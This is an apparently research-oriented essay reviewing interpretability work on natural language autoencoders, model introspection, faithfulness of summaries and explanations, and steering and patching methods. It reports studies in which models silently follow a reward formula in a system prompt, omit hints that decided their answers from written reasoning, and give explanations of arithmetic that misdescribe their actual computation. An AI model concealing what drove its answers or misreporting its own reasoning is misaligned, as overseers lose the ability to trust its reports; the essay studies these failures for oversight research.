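An NLA could be right in every claim about the source and still misdescribe what the model is doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that in this state the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. The second part describes the state's role. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructor's guess.

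They argue that the deletion test doesn't help, because every deleted claim was about the source text. In that test, removing false claims related to the source also hurt the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness to the source rather than truth.

The best reply comes from another Anthropic experiment. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the description of the model's activation to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the resulting difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't include a request for an odd number, so it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose.

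Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice. But they point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and that each would respond to the edit in the same way. They add that the evidence came from watching the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. This is a fair point, but NLAs are still useful. Šekrst and Geld recommend the same procedure as a routine check: edit a claim about what a state does, see whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, steer the model with the difference.

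If the bridge summary helped to identify an activation, that would be some evidence that the activation contains the summary's idea, but not evidence that the model uses that idea when it writes.

### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding truth directly. Mossing also worked on the original method. A judge compared each description with the source, and the verbaliser's reward was higher for true claims and lower for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. For example, one source was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the truth reward described a "likely university setting".

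Using the reward only for a short final phase worked better. The claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, and the NLA kept most of its other skills. The improved NLA also read activations from 28 layers and pooled information from earlier positions. It beat the original on most tests but was no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

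Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. In the four-direction example, the noisy copy may be about equally close to "right" and "up", so the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose between them. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording, because it is also scored on predicting the activation.

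### A network that had to invent its own words

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained a small transformer to fill in hidden squares on boards that showed simple objects on a plain background. They added a second network that turned the transformer's final representation into a sentence of made-up words. The transformer had to rebuild the whole board from that sentence alone, with every square hidden, so a wrong word could cause errors in the rebuilt board. Training also encouraged short sentences.

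The words came to match the features of the boards almost one to one. For most boards with the same background or the same object, the sentences shared a word, usually in the same place. The researchers then composed sentences for over 4,000 boards, and the network drew the intended board in most cases. When they took the change that switched one background to another in one sentence and applied it to a sentence about a different object, they usually got the right result.

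These words were tied to features because the boards were built from a small set of independent parts and the network had to recover every square, so a sentence that named the wrong object produced the wrong board. An NLA's target, by contrast, is a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where one false claim may shift the error by only a fraction of a degree. The toy network also trained together with its language, so its representations could adapt to the words, while the model that an NLA describes stays fixed.

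### What an ordinary stable summary could carry

A settled summary can preserve much less of an activation than an NLA description can. The bridge passage contains about forty tokens, each with its own activation at any given layer, and an NLA writes a new description for each activation. The summary is a single sentence, so a reconstructor that read only the summary would have to make the same guess at every position. It would also make that guess for every other passage with the same summary, so a summary carries less information about the activations in any one passage the more passages it fits.

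The closest published figure for ordinary summaries comes from NLAs, which explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in activations before reinforcement learning. But their texts were much longer than one line and focused on what the model would need to predict the next word, and the reconstructor had trained on thousands of similar texts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shortened finished descriptions to two or three sentences, the variance explained fell substantially. The one-line summary "A safety closure is costing local shops trade" would probably explain even less.

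However, a low score wouldn't show that the summary missed the abstraction. If the idea of a costly precaution accounted for 1 per cent of an activation's variance, a text that captured that idea perfectly and nothing else would score 1 per cent. A text that got the topic, style and grammar right but wrongly said the closure helped the shops could score 70 per cent.

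## Why does the text depart from what the model represents?

A summary can leave out something the model represents, or include something that had no part in producing the summary. At least seven causes can lead to such a mismatch, and several can produce the same wording. Some are harmless, such as a ten-word limit, but others would mislead anyone who treated the summary as a report on the model's internals.

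### A short text has to leave things out

The simplest cause is that short summaries leave content out. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* measured how quickly content disappears as the word limit falls. The researchers had language models use the abstracts of 200 medical trials to answer 21 questions, such as which condition a trial treated. They split the answers into about 116 claims per abstract and checked which claims followed from summaries of 10 to 200 words. Although the abstracts averaged 290 words, GPT-4o's 200-word summaries supported on average only 81 per cent of the claims in each answer, and Llama 3.1's summaries of similar length supported 71 per cent.

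If missing content returns when only the word limit increases, compression probably caused the omission. In this study, longer summaries mostly kept the content of the shorter ones and added to it. Such omissions, like the missing month in the bridge summary, provide almost no evidence about the activations.

### The prompt and the reader decide what matters

Within any word limit, the model still has to select what to include. In the same study, ten-word summaries usually covered the focus of the trial and the condition it treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26 per cent of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently, so the selection did not simply depend on how common a topic was.

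The models also made similar choices each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, five summaries by the same model agreed at about 0.80 on the medical trials and 0.75 on three other collections. But when the researchers asked models to rate how important each topic was, the ratings did not match what the models put in their summaries. A model can therefore select content consistently without being able to describe how it does so.

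The researchers varied the length but not the intended reader, who could matter just as much. A driver wants to know when Mill Lane bridge will reopen, while a shopkeeper wants to know about the lost trade. If changing the reader but not the length makes the missing content appear, selection is the likely cause of the omission.

A new prompt can also change the activations. In one case, a character count entered the J-space only when a question required it. Putting the passage before the instruction reduces this problem, because the activations within the passage are then the same for both readers.

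### Concepts without names

A model may use a feature that no ordinary word describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, came close to testing this by injecting vectors into Claude models and asking whether they noticed an injected thought and what it was about, much as in the "lightning" test. With vectors for 50 ordinary words, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength.

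Random vectors correspond to no particular word. They had to be much stronger than word vectors for the model to detect them, and it still did so on only 9 of 100 trials. It detected reversed word vectors about as often as ordinary ones, though at a higher strength. In both cases it named words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no clear pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these up, but this can't be checked because nobody knows what the vectors mean. If he is right, a model without a suitable word may supply a wrong one instead of none.

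This evidence is indirect because a random vector is not a feature the model learned. The same study suggests that abstract concepts are not harder to name, since Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The concept of a costly precaution may be hard to name only because there is no single word for it.

If the model lacks a word for an idea, its summaries should express that idea in varying ways. One summary might say that a safety measure had backfired and another that repairs were hurting the people they were meant to protect, but the same intervention on the model would remove the idea from both. If selection were the cause, most summaries would not mention the idea. A researcher could also use examples to teach the model an invented word for precautions that do harm, then check whether the word appears in summaries of new passages. The examples might teach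 the concept as well as the word, so the researcher would need to find the model's direction for the concept beforehand.

### One pathway for the answer, another for the explanation

A model can compute an answer one way and explain it another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to the output. To draw the graphs, they replaced the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute with 30 million features.

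When the model added 36 and 59, two groups of features worked in parallel. One group estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other found that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model combined the estimate with the last digit to get 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer within this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, and nothing that matched carrying the 1.

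The last-digit features also affected the output when the model read a list of citations and had to predict the year a journal published a certain volume. Replacing the features for "6 + 9" with those for "9 + 9" changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its own method of adding during training, without any written example to follow. The explanation is wrong as an account of the model's computation, but it still correctly justifies the answer, and many people would take "how did you get that?" as a request for a justification.

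Explanations can also match the computation. In another case, the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia. Features for preeclampsia were active before it wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of a different illness. Nobody knows how common either kind of case is, because attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

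Researchers can test whether a model's answer and its explanation come from separate pathways by changing the features that produce the answer. If the pathways are separate, the answer changes but the explanation still describes the same method. The test has to compare methods instead of numbers, because the model receives its new answer as input and can adjust the arithmetic in its explanation to fit.

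### Working it out from the page

A model asked what it took from a passage can reread it and infer a sensible answer. The answer may be right, but an outside reader could have given it too. Barez and colleagues define the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that, with suitable prompting, a model interpreting itself can reach internal information that studying its behaviour would not reliably reveal. Several experiments suggest that models often don't need such information to describe themselves.

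*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found that a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high sampling temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could judge the temperature just as accurately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar, in which models' stated judgements about sentences tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

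Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments that had seemed to show models reading their own activations. In one experiment, researchers had trained a probe on a model's activations to distinguish descriptions of ethical acts from descriptions of unethical ones, then used the probe's scores to divide new sentences into two groups. After seeing a few labelled examples, the model could predict which group a sentence was in. But it could have done so just by judging whether the act was ethical.

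Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels before training the probe. The probe still yielded a definite direction in the activations, but it no longer had an obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the score it would get by always choosing the larger group.

In another experiment, Llama-3-70B had to predict how strongly its activations favoured a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, and how strongly they favoured a false claim in the prompt. Each question had three possible answers, and the model was right 46 and 54 per cent of the time, respectively. A simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 and 55 per cent of the time.

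*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found the same pattern in models' descriptions of their own behaviour, which fitted other models about as well as the models that wrote them. If an outside model does equally well, that is therefore a sign that the model is inferring its answer from the text. A stronger test is to push the activations towards another concept, such as "flood", while leaving the passage unchanged.

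#### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Experiments with hints show that a model can omit something that decided its answer. Researchers add a cue such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and compare the model's answers with and without it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), these models could leave a hint out of their reasoning even when the answer depended on it.

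Li and colleagues ran their own version with Qwen3-8B, which had to predict whether removing a hint would change its answer. They chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases. Without special training, the model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time.

Models that reason in writing may be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than models without written reasoning, though the study tested only one type of hint. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard benchmarks with unaltered prompts.

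When a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, we can't tell why from the omission alone. The hint might affect the answer through a pathway that bypasses the written reasoning. Or the model might have learned from its training data that good reasoning starts from the question and never mentions a hint.

### What preference training rewards

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's or other models' preferences between responses, which makes the preferred kind of response more probable. If raters like confident, pleasant summaries, the model may learn to write "Repairs will make Mill Lane bridge safe by autumn" instead of mentioning the shops. Raters see only the text, so this training does not directly penalize the model for representing the lost trade in its activations.

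The best evidence that training can separate a model's reports from its internal states comes from experiments that inject concepts into its activations, not from studies of summaries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with open models. At one injection strength, Gemma3-27B detected the concept on 10.8 per cent of trials. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The model both detected and correctly named the concept on 24.1 per cent of trials, up from 4.6 per cent. Evidently, much of the information had been available inside the model but had not reached its text.

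But preference training also seems to have taught the models to distinguish when a thought was present from when it wasn't, as well as making them less likely to report it. Before the later training, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, detections exceeded false alarms only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When this stage was repeated with the preferences reversed, false alarms exceeded detections by 21.8 percentage points.

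*Strangers to Themselves* found that suppression had a real but limited effect on models' descriptions of their own behaviour, and that removing it did not restore accurate self-knowledge. Training can only hide information that the model could otherwise report.

A researcher can test whether preference training caused an omission by giving the same prompt to versions of the model from before and after that training. If the model is avoiding unwelcome content, its omissions should also depend on whether the news is good or bad. For example, it would leave out a loss of trade but mention an equal gain.

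### Words already written

Each token of a summary depends on those before it:

p(y₁, …, y_n | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, including the passage, and y₁ to y_n are the tokens of the summary. An early word can therefore make the model omit content it might otherwise have mentioned. Suppose that 60 per cent of sampled summaries open with "Mill Lane bridge" and 40 per cent with "Shops". If 10 per cent of the first group and all of the second mention the lost trade, it appears in 46 per cent of summaries. Greedy decoding would always choose the more common opening and would probably leave out the lost trade.

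Lindsey and colleagues observed a similar choice between alternatives when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the "grab it" couplet. At the line break, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The finished line ended in "rabbit", so a reader could not have known that "habit" was also a candidate. When the researchers suppressed both words and promoted "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

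If a summary omits content by chance during decoding, that content should appear in some summaries but not others when the model summarises the same passage several times, or return when the researcher supplies a different opening. The activations before the first word are the same in every sample, so they cannot explain the difference. In a chain of summaries, however, the omission becomes permanent because later rounds don't have access to the source.

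### Can models report their own states at all?

Lindsey's experiment is the best-known evidence that language models can sometimes report on their internal states. He defines introspective awareness by four conditions on a model's description of such a state. The description must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state. The state must not influence the description through words the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, and not just be more likely to produce a certain word.

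The injected thoughts meet the first three conditions on successful trials. Opus 4.1 reported the thought before writing the injected word, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own output. The standard Claude models reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree. Lindsey says he did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly.

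In another test, researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it. When they asked about the word afterwards, the model called it an accident. When they also injected a vector for bread into the activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to have used information about its earlier state as well as the text.

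These abilities are unreliable. Opus 4.1 failed on about 80 per cent of trials even under the best conditions. In one trial, it denied detecting an injected thought about the ocean but added that the ocean was calm. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. A request to summarise a passage gives a model even less prompting to report on its internal states.

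Singh and colleagues question what the successful trials show. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The models still couldn't distinguish the two cases when given "manipulated prompt" as a third possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is odd. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so the objection may not apply to those.

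Noticing an injection and naming its content also seem to be different skills. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection in Gemma3-27B to features that respond to disturbances in many directions and switch off a default answer of "no". Naming the concept relied mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. The researchers consider naming less surprising than detection, since adding a "bread" direction late in the model makes it more likely to write "bread".

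A faithful summary needs only this more ordinary ability. If the model writes about a costly precaution because it represents one internally, the summary can be faithful even if the model doesn't represent its own representations. The harder ability would matter if the researcher asked the model to explain where its summary came from.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

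Li and colleagues tested whether training could make such explanations accurate, and whether a model had an advantage in explaining itself over another model explaining it. They first found the answers by experiment, such as by changing an activation or removing a hint and recording what happened. They then trained one model to predict these results about itself and a second model to predict the same results about the first model.

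| What the explainer had to predict | Model explaining itself | Different model, same training | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| The effect of swapping an activation (% exactly right) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| The effect of removing a hint (% exactly right) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The first row is about Llama-3.1-8B and the other two are about Qwen3-8B. In all three rows, the model explaining itself did best. But close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features just as well, scoring about 77. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map between the two models' activations. The advantage on this task may therefore come from having similar activations, not from self-knowledge in any stronger sense. A verbaliser for one Gemma model could likewise name the directions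 of another.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour on a broader task. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour in realistic conversations, but each model's behaviour was predicted just as well by the other model. Li and colleagues used almost the same pair of models, so the difference in results probably comes from the task. The effect of a bare hint may depend on how unsure a model is about a particular question, while a well-informed outsider may be able to guess the effect of rewording an instruction.

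Other results suggest that models have some form of self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than explanations from different model families did, even when those other models were stronger. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that the first model could have done this by running through what it would do, without inspecting its own states.

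Reading the activations directly was no more helpful in the realistic conversations. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, the conversation, a proposed edit and access to an SAE, an NLA or a model trained to answer questions about activations, but none of these tools improved its predictions. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

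### Three causes of one omission

Karvonen and colleagues found the causes of behaviour by editing prompts and sampling new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function, "randomNum(max, min)", in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused the error. The same method can distinguish between possible causes of an omission.

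Suppose a researcher gives a model the bridge passage, calls it a traffic notice and asks for a summary of at most ten words. The model writes "Mill Lane bridge will stay closed for repairs until autumn," which leaves out the shops' loss. A probe tested on carefully matched passages indicates that the activations represent this loss, so the information was probably available to the model. The model may have left it out because ten words are too few (compression), because drivers don't need to know about the shops (selection), or because it learned to avoid bad news (preference training).

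The researcher makes one change at a time and checks whether the summary now mentions the effect on the shops:

| Change | If compression is the cause | If selection is the cause | If preference training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow forty words | Yes | No | No |
| Call the passage local business news | No | Yes | No |
| Say that the shops gained a third in trade | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the shops appear in 4 of 100 summaries with the original prompt, 9 with forty words, 83 when the passage is business news, and 5 when trade has risen. Only the business news change separates the causes, and it points to selection. The rise from 4 to 9 could easily be chance, because the standard error of that difference is about 3.5. An unlucky sample can't explain why the shops were left out, since they were missing from 96 of the 100 original summaries.

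Real results may be harder to interpret because causes can combine. If the summary mentioned the shops only when it was both longer and written for a different reader, length and selection would both be responsible, and changing one thing at a time would miss this. The model might also mention a gain in trade during a closure only because it is surprising, so the third change needs to be tested on several passages in which good and bad news are equally unexpected.

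The researcher could also ask the model why it left out the shops. It might well reply that it was limited to ten words. In this example that explanation would be wrong, because the model still left them out when it was allowed forty, but it would convince anyone who had read the prompt.

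## What experiment would show that a stable summary names an abstraction the model uses?

The most direct test would be to change how a model represents a concept, then check whether its stable summary and its answers on a separate task both change. No published study appears to have done this, or to have combined repeated summarising with any test on activations.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) came closest to this experiment in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They changed the activations of thirteen open models as the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed a direction for positive sentiment from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, and adding it to the activations made the summaries more positive. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average sentiment score of news summaries rose from −0.08 to 0.20, and reached 0.79 at twice the strength.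 But the models summarised each text only once, and no second task tested whether the directions mattered outside summaries. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared models before and after training on summarisation and found the largest changes in the middle layers, but did not link any particular summary to a feature.

A full experiment would collect stable summaries, keep the claims that depend on the source, find a direction for each claim, change that direction as the model reads new passages, and measure the effect on both the summary and another task.

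### Claims that settle and still depend on the source

The researcher could start with 300 short passages on many topics. Half would describe a costly precaution, and each of these would have a partner, like the matched passages for testing probes. The partner would use almost the same words, but the loss would come before the precaution. The model would summarise each passage ten times in a row, using three prompts and five random seeds per prompt, which gives 300 × 3 × 5 = 4,500 chains.

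This variety is necessary because several things can determine where a chain ends. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of language models and studied how the starting text, the instructions and the model affected the outcome. Properties such as toxicity drifted towards particular values more strongly than properties such as length did.

The procedure itself can also produce a striking result. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) reports a sharp transition, measured to three decimal places, that came entirely from the way the researchers fed outputs back in. The transition was reproducible but gave no information about any model, although other measurements from the same set-up did. The study recommends changing one factor at a time and checking which measurements change. Here, that would mean changing the prompt while keeping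 the passages fixed, and changing the passages while keeping the prompt fixed.

The claim that a precaution did harm would pass if it appeared at the end of, say, 80 per cent of the chains that start from costly precautions but only 10 per cent of those that start from their partners. If the rates were 80 and 75 per cent, the model would probably just tend to produce that kind of story wherever the chain started.

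The researcher should also test some claims that appear in the first summary but not in later ones. If stability indicates what the model uses, the model should use settled claims more than equally decodable claims that drop out. One claim of each kind would be too few, so the experiment might need twenty of each.

### Choosing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction for a claim is to subtract averages:

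Δμ = mean(h | harm) − mean(h | no harm)

Here h is the activation at the end of a passage. As with a probe, these passages should cover different topics from the final test passages.

Trained probes tend to be poor at changing a model's behaviour, so a probe may be a poor choice here even though it has already detected the claim. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is close to zero if any one of them is.

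| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model far better than either method. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, so good detection was weak evidence that a direction was useful.

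Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why the two uses come apart. They studied a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. When λ is large, the direction is close to the difference of means. When λ is small, it avoids parts of the activation that vary a lot for other reasons, which makes it better at classifying texts.

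Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the concept of a costly precaution raised both by 1. If the first number had a variance of 9 for unrelated reasons and the second a variance of 1, a probe with λ near zero would weight them 1/9 and 1, although the concept affects both equally. Moving the activation along the probe's direction would therefore mainly change the second number and leave out most of the concept's usual effect on the first.

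Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that a direction could not score higher just by being more disruptive. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

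SAE entries may be better than the table suggests if researchers choose them well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* kept only entries that made their own associated words more likely. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for those layers, so the paper's scores were already higher before filtering. The filter also removes weak entries from the average, which doesn't help a researcher whose concept has only a weak entry.

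Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose entries whose activity predicted the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these entries worked almost as well as a common form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. However, the tags were for simple topics such as baseball, and prompting also worked better on them than on the benchmark's usual concepts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the entries with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering.

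It is therefore sensible for the experiment to try the difference of means first and an SAE entry second. Most of this evidence is about topics, sentiment and particular words, and a causal idea such as a costly precaution may be harder to steer with any of these methods.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Once the researcher has a direction, they can change it in three standard ways. Activation patching copies all or part of an activation from one run of the model into another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) illustrates it with the sentences "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", each followed by "the student will be seen by the". If an activation from the linguist run makes the model finish the actor sentence with "linguist", that activation carried information about who will see the student.

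Steering adds a multiple of the direction, while ablation removes whatever makes an activation differ from the average along that direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses both to study how a model settles on a language. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average activation, the three changes are:

- Patching along v: h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v
- Steering: h′ = h + αv
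- Ablation: h′ = h − (v·(h − μ)) v

Suppose v·h is usually 3 for costly precautions and −1 for their harmless partners, with an average of 1. Patching from the partner changes the bridge passage's value from 3 to −1. Steering with α = −4 has the same effect here, but it would move a passage that starts at 1 past −1 to −3. Ablation changes 3 to the average of 1, only halfway to −1. The direction could therefore look influential under patching but unimportant under ablation.

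Researchers often fix an SAE entry's activity at a chosen value α. If the entry's activity was z and its direction is d, this adds (α − z)d to the activation. Setting α to zero is a form of ablation, and setting it high is a form of steering.

Steering tests whether a direction can change the output, while ablation tests whether the model needs that direction. A third method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns which small set of directions researchers must swap between two runs to change the answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) criticises studies that treat results from all three as one body of evidence. In a study of whether models answer questions truthfully, only Distributed Alignment Search put a limit on how many directions carried the effect, which was between one and five.

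For the bridge passage, patching from the partner is the best starting point because the model actually produces the new value along v. The researcher should patch every token of the passage after the changed word, since the positions that matter can differ between layers. In the linguist example, patching worked at the word itself in early layers and at the end of the text in later ones. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites work showing that patching results can change substantially with the pair of prompts and the measure of success, so the researcher should choose both before seeing any results.

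### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can push an activation outside the range the model normally produces, even when every part of the new activation comes from a natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations of some class lie within distance r of the origin, with one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the origin and therefore outside that range.

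Grant and colleagues found such shifts with all three methods they examined: patching along an average difference, reconstruction with an SAE, and Distributed Alignment Search. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that are usually inactive and might even produce the output the researcher hoped for. In that case, a successful intervention would be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

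In Braun and colleagues' study, steering at strengths above about 2 made models invent facts in their summaries that fitted the direction, and higher strengths made them repeat words associated with it. Larger models degraded less. Steering strongly towards costly precautions could likewise make a model invent bankrupt shops in a story that has none. The researcher should use the weakest steering that works, check how much it changes predictions on unrelated text, and compare the altered activations with natural ones.

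Another problem is that a direction may only make the model more likely to write a particular word. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplifying one entry made a model describe a girl whose hair was a mess, and amplifying it further made the model write "hair" over and over. A measure that counts related words could not distinguish a direction for costly precautions from one that makes the model write "costing".

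Directions found just before the model writes are especially likely to have this problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that changed whether a model began its answer with a refusal. It concludes that the direction shows where the model writes its commitment to refuse, but not how it computes that commitment. For the bridge passage, the researcher should intervene while the model is reading and include a task whose answer is not a word associated with the concept, as in the J-lens swap that changed the number of legs the model gave as its answer.

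Backup pathways cause the opposite error by making an important representation seem unimportant. If the model has two routes to the same answer, removing one may change nothing. This is Munigety's explanation for why GPT-2 still chose the right name after losing fifteen features that tracked names. The effect of removing a single feature also depended on sentence structure. Removing one reduced the preference for the right name by an average of 0.89 with the original structure but only 0.42 with a different one, even though the features still responded strongly. An intervention that works on one phrasing of a passage therefore needs testing on others.

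In the proposed experiment, if the researcher changes the passage's activations only from layer 15 onwards, the instruction's tokens can still get information from the unchanged passage in the first 14 layers. Repeating the intervention from several starting layers would show whether this affects the result.

Every intervention also needs a comparison with random directions of the same size. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes could predict whether a model's answer would bypass its written reasoning, but steering along the probe's direction changed none of 726 such cases, and random directions did no worse. The comparison should use several random directions, because Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found single draws unreliable in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They used 20 and gave each one the same choice of strengths as the real direction. Directions for unrelated concepts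 would be a stricter control, because the model is likely to be more sensitive to directions it normally uses than to arbitrary ones.

### The summary and the second task

The second task must require the concept without inviting the model to repeat its summary. After the passage, the model could choose which of two cases is more similar:

> A. A pharmacy withdraws a contaminated drug, and patients go without treatment.
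>
> B. A pharmacy withdraws a contaminated drug, and patients switch to another.

Both options are about drugs, so the model can't choose between them from the passage's topic alone. It answers with a single letter, and the researcher would randomly assign the letters to the options. Because the passage comes before the instruction, the researcher can make the same change to the same activations before asking for either a summary or a choice. The intervention should not change the answer to a third question, such as which month the bridge closed. If it does, it has probably damaged the model's reading in general.

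There is good reason to expect that some interventions will change a model's summary without changing how it does the task, and vice versa. Steele and colleagues gave small open models the colour of an object and a rule that used the colour to decide who should receive it. One set of directions changed the reported colour but not the recipient, and another changed the recipient but not the reported colour. This separation was clear in Qwen2.5-3B and weaker in Falcon3-3B. So a model can represent even a single colour separately for reporting and for inference.

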